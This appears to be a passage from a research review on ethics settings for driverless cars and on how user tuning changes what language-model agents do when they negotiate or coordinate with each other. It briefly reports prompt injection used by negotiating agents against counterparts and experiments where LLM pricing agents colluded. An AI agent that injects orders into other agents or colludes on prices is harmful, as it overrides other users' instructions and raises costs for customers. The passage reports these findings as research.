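Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

People answered differently about cars they might buy. Asked to imagine riding with a family member, they rated how likely they would be to buy each type of car on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's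 cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to buy a car that protects its passengers while relying on others not to do the same. A government could require every car to minimize deaths, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. If people kept driving themselves as a result, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented. Participants were paid 25 cents and had to imagine a product that nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last.

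### The case for a mandatory setting

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should fix one ethics setting for all cars instead of letting users choose a personal one. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the main steps of their argument, which runs as follows:

1. People disagree about what a car should do in a dilemma, so letting each user decide seems to respect everyone's views.
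2. But anyone on the road may be in the car that has to choose, or may be one of the people it could hit.
3. Everyone is safest if all cars minimize deaths.
4. Whatever the others do, each user is safer still with a car that puts its own passengers first.
5. Users who would accept the risk of being sacrificed notice that selfish users are taking advantage of them, and switch.
6. Free choice therefore ends with nearly all cars set selfishly and more people dying.
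7. Only the state can prevent this, most easily by binding manufacturers to the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a student presentation of the article, gives the article's numerical example. Three people travel in two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. In a dilemma, the people in one of the cars must die. If all cars minimize deaths, only the person traveling alone dies. If all cars are selfish and each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses, 1 or 2 people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths.

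One of the three is called Johanna. The same assumptions give her chance of dying for each combination of settings:

| | Others minimize deaths | Others protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimizes deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna's car protects its passengers** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car has to choose, which happens in one dilemma in six. In that case the selfish setting saves her and kills the other two. This makes the choice of setting a prisoner's dilemma, because the selfish setting lowers her risk of dying by 1/6 whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses it, her risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

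### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends on people choosing selfishly. Johanna's selfish setting changes the outcome only when it kills two strangers to save her, so she has reason to choose it only if she values her own life more than twice as much as a stranger's. With ten pedestrians at risk, she would have to value her own life more than ten times as much.

The evidence on whether people would choose selfish cars is mixed. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, found that few wanted a selfish car for themselves. In the UK, 46% preferred to buy a car that saved the most lives and 23% one that saved its occupants. In Japan, 57% preferred one that saved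 pedestrians and 16% one that saved occupants. However, the share choosing to save occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan when participants imagined a young family member often riding with them. Parents may therefore behave much as Gogoll and Müller expect, even if most other buyers don't.

People may also be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma may be milder in ordinary traffic.

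A second premise is that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. Someone who always drives alone would die in all of the example's dilemmas under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. Someone who always travels with a companion would never die under the mandatory setting. So the mandatory setting reduces deaths overall, but it isn't in everybody's interest unless people judge it without knowing how they will travel. Pedestrians have the clearest reason to support it, since they have no car to set and gain nothing from other people's freedom to choose.

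All of this would hold even if cars were easy to predict. If every car put its passengers first, everyone would know what to expect, but more people would still die. A pedestrian with half a second to react would also gain little from knowing a car's setting.

Predictability matters more when two cars have to choose at the same time. Suppose they meet on a mountain road and one must leave it to prevent a collision. If both are set to put other people first, both may leave the road when only one needed to. As in the room booking, the cars need a rule that gives them different roles, such as that the car going downhill leaves the road.

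### Leaving the choice to the passenger

Many people want to choose their car's ethics themselves. Even *Here's a Terrible Idea*, the think tank IEET's reprint of Patrick Lin's 2014 essay against adjustable settings, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents preferred a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, examine how the law might treat such a choice. Their imaginary control has three modes. The altruistic one puts other people first, the egoistic one puts passengers first, and the impartial one gives every life equal weight.

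Their best argument is that the person whose life is at stake can justify the decision more easily than a programmer can. Suppose a human driver who did nothing to create a danger stays on course and kills several pedestrians, because swerving would have killed the driver. Many legal systems would excuse this as an act of necessity. A programmer who made the same choice in advance would probably have no such excuse, having never been in danger. The knob returns the decision to the passenger. If the passenger is not at risk, the knob has no effect and the car minimizes deaths.

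The excuse of necessity may not apply so easily to a passenger, though, because it suits someone with no time to think, and a passenger could set the knob calmly months before a crash. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the usual legal distinction between killing by swerving and killing by staying on course. A court might decide that choosing in advance also weakens the excuse of necessity.

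Even with that excuse, the passenger could owe compensation, so insurers would probably charge more for the egoistic mode, which would discourage its use without a ban. Suppose a person expects to face a dilemma like Johanna's once in a million years of driving. The egoistic mode then lowers their annual risk of death by one in six million. Someone willing to pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death should pay less than $2 a year for that reduction, so even a small surcharge could outweigh the benefit. This weakens the claim that only a mandate can work, if buyers respond to the actual risk rather than to how frightening the scenario is.

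The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with continuous positions. Suppose the knob gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted harms are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted harm of staying on course would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although with equal weights it would have swerved. Even someone who knew the knob's exact position would need the car's risk estimates to predict whether it would swerve.

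### When a mandate keeps people out of safer cars

Takaguchi and colleagues use the term "utility paradox" for the possibility that a rule meant to minimize deaths would put so many people off driverless cars that more people would die. The table shows what share of their participants said they would be likely to buy a driverless car.

| Condition | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No crash setting mentioned | 74% | 82% |
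| All cars must save their occupants | 47% | – |
| All cars must save pedestrians | – | 60% |
| At least one of the three possible mandates | 77% | 79% |

They conclude that a personal setting would lead to the highest uptake. But participants never rated how likely they would be to buy a car in a market with free choice. They answered the question behind the first row before the survey had described any crash settings. The last row is a better guide because it counts everyone who would accept at least one of the three settings. Even so, a person might feel differently about buying a car if other people's cars had different settings.

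If the answers are roughly right, the effect on deaths could be very large. Suppose a driverless car causes 90% fewer deaths than a human-driven one, and deaths are proportional to the number of cars of each kind. With 77% uptake, deaths would fall to about 31% of their present level, and with 47% uptake to about 58%. Even if the mandatory setting kept driverless cars from killing anyone, the remaining human drivers would still cause 53% of the present number of deaths, so no crash setting could make up for that much lost uptake.

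Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will buy in ten years. British participants treated a switch from saving the most lives to saving pedestrians as equivalent to a £10,700 increase in the price of a car, which is far too much for such a rare event. They may have been reacting to a vivid story that they would hardly think about when buying a car. Governments could also change what people buy by subsidizing driverless cars or restricting human driving. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest allowing personal settings at first, then mandating a single setting once most human-driven cars are gone.

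The same data suggest that a small amount of choice might be enough. In the UK, 68% would buy a car under at least one of two mandates, one to save the most lives and one to save occupants. In Japan, 72% would buy one under a mandate to save pedestrians or a mandate to save occupants. Because people in the two countries differ in which settings they accept, a single worldwide mandate would probably suit at least one country badly.

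### No setting, or a default with limits

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings because a user whose car sacrifices strangers uses them merely as a means to survival, without their consent, and a state that mandates sacrifices does the same. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission similarly held that one life must not be offset against another.

Bracanović also offers an argument aimed at people who care mainly about consequences. Most of them would oppose letting doctors kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals. A rule that could kill a pedestrian because three other people were nearby might make people afraid of streets, which they use every day. Bracanović admits that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but thinks that cars with no rule for choosing between lives would still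 do better than selfish ones and avoid the moral damage.

It is unclear how afraid people would be. They already accept the risk of being killed by a careless driver, and the mandatory setting would reduce their overall risk. Bracanović replies that the organ scheme could also improve average survival and would still horrify people. But the hospital visitor was in no danger until the doctors acted, whereas everyone in a driverless car's dilemma may already be in its path. The comparison works better for a bystander on the sidewalk whom the car would hit only by swerving.

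A car without an ethics setting still needs a default response in crash scenarios. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, favors braking. This is the most predictable of the proposals, because a pedestrian who knows that a car will brake in its lane knows which way to move to avoid it.

But braking covers only the last moments before a crash. Krügel argues that automated cars distribute risk among road users all the time, whether or not anyone programmed them to. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the space it leaves affects both the cyclist's risk and that of oncoming traffic. Bracanović quotes an example, from a later paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which two companies' cars both prevent 80% of road deaths. With the first company's cars, half of the remaining deaths are pedestrians and half are passengers. With the second's, nine in ten are pedestrians. For every 100 road deaths before these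 cars, 10 pedestrians would still die with the first company's cars and 18 with the second's. Buyers would prefer the second company, and pedestrians would be worse off even though neither company offered an ethics setting.

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a compromise in which the state mandates the default and users have limited control over it. Many people never change a default, so most cars would have the same settings, while people with strong objections could change theirs instead of avoiding driverless cars. The difficulty is whether to offer a selfish setting. If one is offered, the users who most want to shift risk onto others will choose it, but without one the mandate may still put off many of the buyers the compromise was meant to keep.

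### Driving styles that users can already choose

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises, and users can choose among several speed profiles, including a cautious one called Sloth. In October 2025, Tesla released an update with a profile called Mad Max, a name it had used in 2018 for a mode it tested but didn't release. In the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promises "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile.

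According to Particle's *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode*, owners and influencers posted clips of FSD going 85 mph on highways with a limit of 65, and 65 mph where the limit was 35. Such clips can show that FSD drove this fast, but people post the most dramatic ones, so the clips don't show how often it does so or whether another profile would have behaved differently.

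The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), contacted Tesla that month for more information about Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome or restricted the profile.

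NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of FSD before the update, on October 7 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It covers about 2.88 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the investigation started from 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

The investigation concerns cars that ran red lights, entered opposing lanes, misused turn lanes or ignored signals at railroad crossings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in December, does not mention Mad Max or speed profiles. It requires Tesla to provide 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version and the car's speed when it first alerted the driver, but not the selected profile. Tesla must also hand over vehicle logs, which may show the profile. Unless investigators know which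 profile was selected, they cannot tell whether the more aggressive profiles lead to more violations. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers.

Two other federal cases are also separate from the Mad Max inquiry. One examines how FSD performs in poor visibility, and NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The other began in October 2026 with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and does not mention any profile chosen by a passenger.

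### What vehicle rules limit

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can act later if it finds a defect. Speed limits bind the driver, so a maker can offer a fast driving profile and leave the user responsible for speeding. Europe requires approval before sale, which lets regulators examine a profile first, but companies can still press them for a lighter review. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pushed the Dutch vehicle authority to scale back its review of FSD and objected to a €365,000 bill as an EU vote approached.

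Some rules limit what any profile could do. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A profile designed to exceed speed limits could hardly meet either standard. But both standards apply to cars that drive themselves, and the person supervising FSD still counts as the driver. For human drivers, the EU requires new cars to have speed assistance, which the driver can override.

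Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving addresses crash dilemmas by requiring makers to put human life above other interests and forbidding them to weigh lives by personal characteristics, such as age. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world in regulating these cars but calls the act's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

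### Settings whose costs fall on other people

Driving 20 miles at 85 mph instead of 65 saves a little over four minutes but makes the braking distance 71% longer, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The user saves time, while people in other cars share the danger. They also put up with extra braking and lane changes, which in the simulated fleet came mostly from differences in target speed. A profile's popularity therefore measures only its value to the people who choose it.

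Telling others about a car's setting would only partly help. If a car displayed a sign saying it was in Mad Max mode, nearby drivers would probably make room for it, which would reward its user, as in the game of chicken. A pedestrian about to be hit could do almost nothing with the knowledge that the car was in egoistic mode. When a warning would not prevent the harm, a regulator has to limit the setting or make its user pay for it.

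One way to make someone pay for the harm is to hold the user responsible, but this works only if someone can establish afterward which profile was active. Carmakers should therefore at least record the active profile and report it with every crash, which is a much smaller demand than banning a profile.

The utility paradox is a reason not to ban Mad Max right away. An impatient user who can't select it may accept a slower profile, or may turn FSD off and speed manually. To tell which is more likely, a regulator would need to know the crash rate for each profile on comparable roads, and how often drivers take over when only the slower profiles are available.

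## What tuning does to language-model agents that deal with each other

Agents like Ana's and Ben's should be easier to study than cars. Researchers can run the same negotiation between language-model agents thousands of times and change only the instructions, whereas a regulator can learn the crash rate of a driving profile only after crashes happen. In the experiments so far, users' instructions have sometimes greatly changed what agents did and sometimes made no measurable difference.

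### Whether instructions change what agents do

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had copies of one model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent chose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. For example, the industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, and the citizen could buy cheap goods or green ones. The payoffs made it an equilibrium for all four to choose the harmful action in 12 of the 53 scenarios, and the green action in the other 41.

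Some agents received a persona, a short description of their role's identity and motives. Others received only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. Some saw a full table of payoffs, while others had to infer the payoffs from a story. In the 12 harmful scenarios, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached the harmful equilibrium in 90% of 60 runs when it saw the payoffs and had no persona, but almost never did with a persona. For a smaller Qwen model, the rate fell from 65% to almost zero. A Llama model and a Mistral model never reached the harmful equilibrium in any condition.

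The shift of 90 percentage points comes from one model, and from comparing a persona with no persona, whereas two users would normally give their agents different personas. The measure also magnifies small changes, because a run counts only if all four agents choose the harmful action. If a persona makes the activist campaign regardless of the payoffs, the rate falls to zero even if the other three agents behave as before.

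Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that agents without personas respond more strongly to the payoffs. But in the 41 green scenarios, when the larger Qwen model had no persona, showing it the payoff table cut the share of runs that reached an equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. This casts doubt on the conclusion, because agents that followed the payoffs well should have reached an equilibrium more often. The agents may have misread the 16-row table, or favored whichever action looked selfish. Either way, someone who knew the payoffs would have predicted these agents' behavior badly.

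The wording of a persona also affected the outcome. Across seven versions of the personas, the same scenario produced between two and three different outcomes on average, and sometimes five. Some versions also changed how much weight the agent should give to its payoffs, so not all of the variation came from phrasing. Still, if Ben learned only that Ana's agent "represents an activist", he might not know what it would do.

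Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether agents' instructions affected sales or prices in a real market and detected no effect. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about items, prices and negotiating style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions. One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another asked the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents then posted offers and haggled in the office chat without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

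For research, Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker Claude model. The table shows the estimated effects of instructions and models. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
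| Aggressive sellers: chance that an item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive sellers: price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive buyers: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |
| Stronger model selling: price received | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Stronger model buying: price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The stronger model clearly helped, in a market where the median price was $12. The effect of the instructions is much less certain than "no effect" suggests. Based on the p-value, the result for aggressive buyers is compatible with anything from saving about $3 per item to overpaying by about $4.50. That range includes a benefit as large as the stronger model's.

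Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions at random. Claude read the interviews afterward and judged which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those employees' items had asking prices about $26 higher and sold for about $6 more, perhaps partly because the items were better.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. The small Qwen models may have followed a role more literally than Claude did, although the Llama model, also small, hardly reacted. The four-role game forced a choice between two actions, so a modest change in an agent's leanings could flip the outcome. In haggling, by contrast, an agent that opens low can still end up near the usual price after a few counteroffers.

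Another difference between the instructions was that a persona set what an agent cared about, while "negotiate hard" mainly changed how an agent pursued a low price, which every buyer's agent was already seeking. One employee's agent, which spoke throughout as an exasperated cowboy, offered $55 for a folding bike listed at $75, and the two agents settled on $65.

A much larger experiment did find effects of style. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over things like the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth. Warmer agents reached deals more often but got less out of them, while dominant agents got more.

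If warmth affects whether a deal happens at all, counterparts have reason to care about it, even though it is officially a matter of tone in ChatGPT. But the entrants chose their own wording, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how clearly they explained the task.

Some strategies in the competition had no equivalent in human bargaining. One that Vaccaro and colleagues list as effective is prompt injection, which means sending a message meant to be treated as an order by the other agent. A user who can enter free text can therefore tune an agent to try to override its counterpart's instructions, which a slider for warmth would not allow.

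Anthropic notes that its finding is in tension with the work of Imas, Lee and Misra. In their *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Even when agents faced different counterparts, the differences depended on who had written their instructions, although the agents had no information about those people. The writer mattered as much as shared code or information, and often more. Ben therefore can't assume that Ana's agent will behave like his just because both run on the same model.

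### How well identical agents coordinate

Tuning can disrupt coordination only if agents coordinate to begin with. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. When several wanted the same goal, each independently named the robot that should have it.

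Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both finish within 5 steps if robot 2 goes to G and robot 1 goes to H, but if they swap goals, robot 2 needs 8 steps.

The robots faced 8,511 such conflicts. Five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99.0% of the time. The other two, both Llama models, agreed 70.7% and 60.6% of the time. If each robot named one of the pair at random, the two would agree half the time.

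Conditions were favorable because, in every trial, all the robots used identical models and knew this from their prompts. They also saw the same distances and shared a single payoff, so each could calculate the best answer and expect the others to do the same. Ana's and Ben's agents, however, serve people who want different things, and neither agent sees what the other's user wants. The experiment therefore shows what identical agents can do, but provides little evidence about differently tuned ones.

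Sinishaw and colleagues also show that perfect predictability can be inefficient. They compared the models' choices with a fixed rule that always gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number. The robots could not disagree about which of them got the goal, but the rule ignored how far the others then had to travel. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average when they made their own choices. With Qwen2.5-VL, for example, they took 15.4 steps instead of 18.1.

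### Conventions that differ between identical agents

When there is no best answer to calculate, agents need a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that language-model agents can develop one through repeated meetings in a population where any agent can meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each agent dealt with only three neighbors. In each round, two neighbors chose one of ten letters, each gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

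In 2,000 test prompts without memory, the model chose the letters about equally often, so no letter was an obvious focal point. The agents' later choices fit a simple rule: expect the next partner to do what recent partners had done, and choose the best reply. Under this rule, an agent whose partners had chosen P in three of its last five meetings would expect to earn 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points by choosing P.

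Whether the agents settled on one convention depended on how the network connected them. Networks with tight clusters, or with long paths between agents, kept more competing conventions than well-connected networks did. Giving agents longer memories made the clustered and long-path networks settle sooner, but with more than one convention still in use. It made well-connected networks settle more slowly. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often than agents in tight neighborhoods did.

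Identical settings are therefore not enough to make agents predictable to each other. Two departments' agents could use the same model and preset, develop different habits for moving meetings, and surprise each other at the first joint meeting. An agent's memory also affects its choices much as a setting does, but outsiders can't see that memory.

A tester who knows what an agent sees can still forecast a population's behavior. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how likely a single Mistral 7B agent was to share a social media post, given how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of these numbers and each of four posts. They then used the measurements to forecast how the posts would spread among 1,000 such agents, and compared the forecasts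 with the actual spread.

The forecasts worked only if they used both the number of accounts an agent followed and the number that had shared the post. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, and forecasts based on it alone were often wrong about the point at which a post would take off.

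Baumann and Starnini write that a test may also give inaccurate results if it leaves out personas, so a company would need to repeat such measurements for each preset.

### Agents that talk and still fail to agree

Ana's and Ben's agents could simply message each other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested how much this helps. Two agents drew on a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone, for private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any resource, both got nothing. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when it saw all the information.

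When the projects conflicted most, copies of the same model achieved 63% of the best possible joint reward if they could exchange messages and 18% if they could not. Even with messages, they ordered too much in about 30% of rounds. Some kept to an early proposal or split the resources equally when another division would have earned a higher joint reward. Others did not keep track of what they had agreed. Yao and colleagues conclude that too little exchange of information does not fully explain the gap. If so, disclosing every setting would not fully solve the problem.

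They also paired different models with each other. The table shows the results for the most conflicting projects.

| Pair | Share of best joint reward achieved | Rounds with excess orders | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
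| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Two of the three mixed pairs clearly did better than either of their models did when paired with itself, and the third did about as well as its better model did. The mixed pairs gained mostly by avoiding excess orders, since none reached the best joint result more often than GPT-5 mini did with itself. The agents' different habits may have kept them from grabbing the same resources. When the projects were fully compatible, this advantage shrank, and pairs that included Qwen did worse than Qwen's partner did with itself.

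Other tests of mixed pairs don't show that mixing models generally helps or hurts. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on the card game Hanabi. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when teamed with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, whereas older game-playing agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), every mixed pair did worse than its better member did alone. Each pair included GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, so its limited ability may explain much of the loss. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) put models from four families in a stag hunt, a game where cooperating gives the best result only if the others cooperate too. They failed every time without messages but succeeded about half the time with one-word messages, usually by sending "stag".

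These results can't show how much harm a difference in users' priorities would do, because two models differ in ability, training and habits. Two users of the same model may differ only in how much they mind waiting.

### When agents are too much alike

Sameness can itself cause failures. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people questions with many possible answers, such as naming a city or a color. One group of people just answered. Another earned a bonus for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different answer. The models received similar instructions but no bonus. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

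| | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model matched each other's answers far more often than people did, even when they had no reason to match. This helped them when the task rewarded matching and hurt them when it rewarded differing. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 92% or 93% of the time under each of the three instructions.

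The models usually reasoned correctly about the task. When told to differ, they wrote about choosing something obscure, but often chose the same obscure thing. They could have avoided this by choosing at random, but they did that poorly. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies still agreed 12% of the time. For questions with 100 possible answers, truly random picks would agree only 1% of the time.

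Users can make a model's output more random by raising its temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. This improved results on tasks that rewarded agents for making different choices, but worsened them on tasks that rewarded matching choices. No single temperature is best for both kinds of task, so a user who changes it for creative writing could also affect how well the agent coordinates. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself changed agreement rates by only about two percentage points.

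Copies of the same model may get better at choosing different actions as models improve. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games without communication, where each was told that the other player ran the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. In games that reward different choices, several open models scored below −0.5. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better and beat the equilibrium in nearly all the games. However, the researchers tested these two only in pairs.

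Correlated mistakes are harder to avoid because the agents don't detect them. Ballestero and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that when language models answer a question wrongly, they tend to give the same wrong answer. The earlier hiring example, in which two firms' agents read either CVs or letters, also shows how correlated mistakes affect applicants.

If both agents read CVs, 31% of highly productive applicants get no offer from either firm because their CVs happen to look weak. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 27% of highly productive applicants get no offer. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects then has a 48% chance of an offer from the other, compared with no chance when both read the same source. Each firm's own records might look normal in both cases, so a firm that checked only its own hiring could miss the problem.

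Agents that predict each other well can also harm outsiders. If two shops' pricing agents each predict that the other will keep its price high, both can keep their prices high without exchanging messages, and their customers pay more. Manoranjan and Gaikwad cite experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model agents colluded on prices.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) explains in theory how a shared provider could lead seemingly independent clients to cooperate. Suppose one provider's model guides 90% of clients and another's guides 10%, and clients meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors −4 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector 0.

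The large provider guides most people on both sides, so its clients mostly face each other, and it does best by telling them all to cooperate. They average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average −0.4.

The model assumes that clients follow their provider's instructions. If a single client of the large provider could tune an agent to defect, that client would also average −0.4, so letting clients tune their agents freely would tend to break up the cooperation. This would be a loss if the clients were colleagues sharing a calendar, but if the clients were sellers keeping prices high, their customers would gain.

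### What happens when values vary across a population

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn enough each day to survive. The agents shared three workplaces and could send messages, give each other resources or attack. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition or the desire for power. They first did this in all the agents. Then, for three of the values, they varied the share of agents that held the value from none to all in steps of 25 percentage points.

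Weakening benevolence in every agent made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening the desire for power kept it small, while changing some other values had little effect. The community's survival changed abruptly when either about 25% of agents had weakened benevolence or about 75% had a stronger desire for power.

These tipping points resemble the one in the calendar-and-chat model, but that one depended on what agents expected of each other. An agent that attacks its neighbors does damage even if they expect the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured how many agents survived, which doesn't show whether they had become harder to predict.

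Personas don't always change what a group does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports consistent results across personas in a cooperation game on a network.

Ballestero and colleagues came closer to measuring how variety affects coordination in a variation on the experiment with cities and colors. They gave each model 50 personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human participants. Copies of the same model then agreed less often, which hurt them when the task rewarded matching and helped them when it rewarded differing. But averaged over all pairs of models, the personas made matching harder without making differing easier. Adding variety seems to have helped only when the agents were nearly identical to begin with. However, users who tune an agent mainly specify its preferences, which these demographic personas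 didn't describe.

None of these experiments gave agents different users' values, paired every agent with every other, and counted how often they mispredicted each other. *Agentic Interactions* paired agents with different counterparts, but it measured how much the outcomes varied. Varied outcomes don't show that agents are hard to predict, since an agent that always insists on an unusual price can be very easy to predict.

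The negotiation competition came close, because every agent met every other, but the main analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues relates each agent's results only to its own warmth and dominance. It shows how a warm agent does on average, but not whether two dominant agents fail to reach a deal much more often than a dominant agent and a warm one. The researchers could find this out from the same records by sorting the results by both agents' scores. Even then, the entrants were trying to win prizes, so their instructions may not resemble those of people who want an agent to reflect their own priorities.

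*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) suggests a way to control the settings precisely. Researchers would give each agent target levels, such as 50 out of 100 for warmth and for dominance, and then check with questionnaires and human ratings that the agent kept to them. They could do the same with readiness to yield or the importance of finishing quickly. Before each move, every agent would predict what its counterpart would do. Researchers would run all the pairings twice, once with the settings hidden and once with them disclosed, to measure how many wrong predictions disclosure prevents and how much the remaining ones worsen the results.

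## How outsiders can learn an agent's settings

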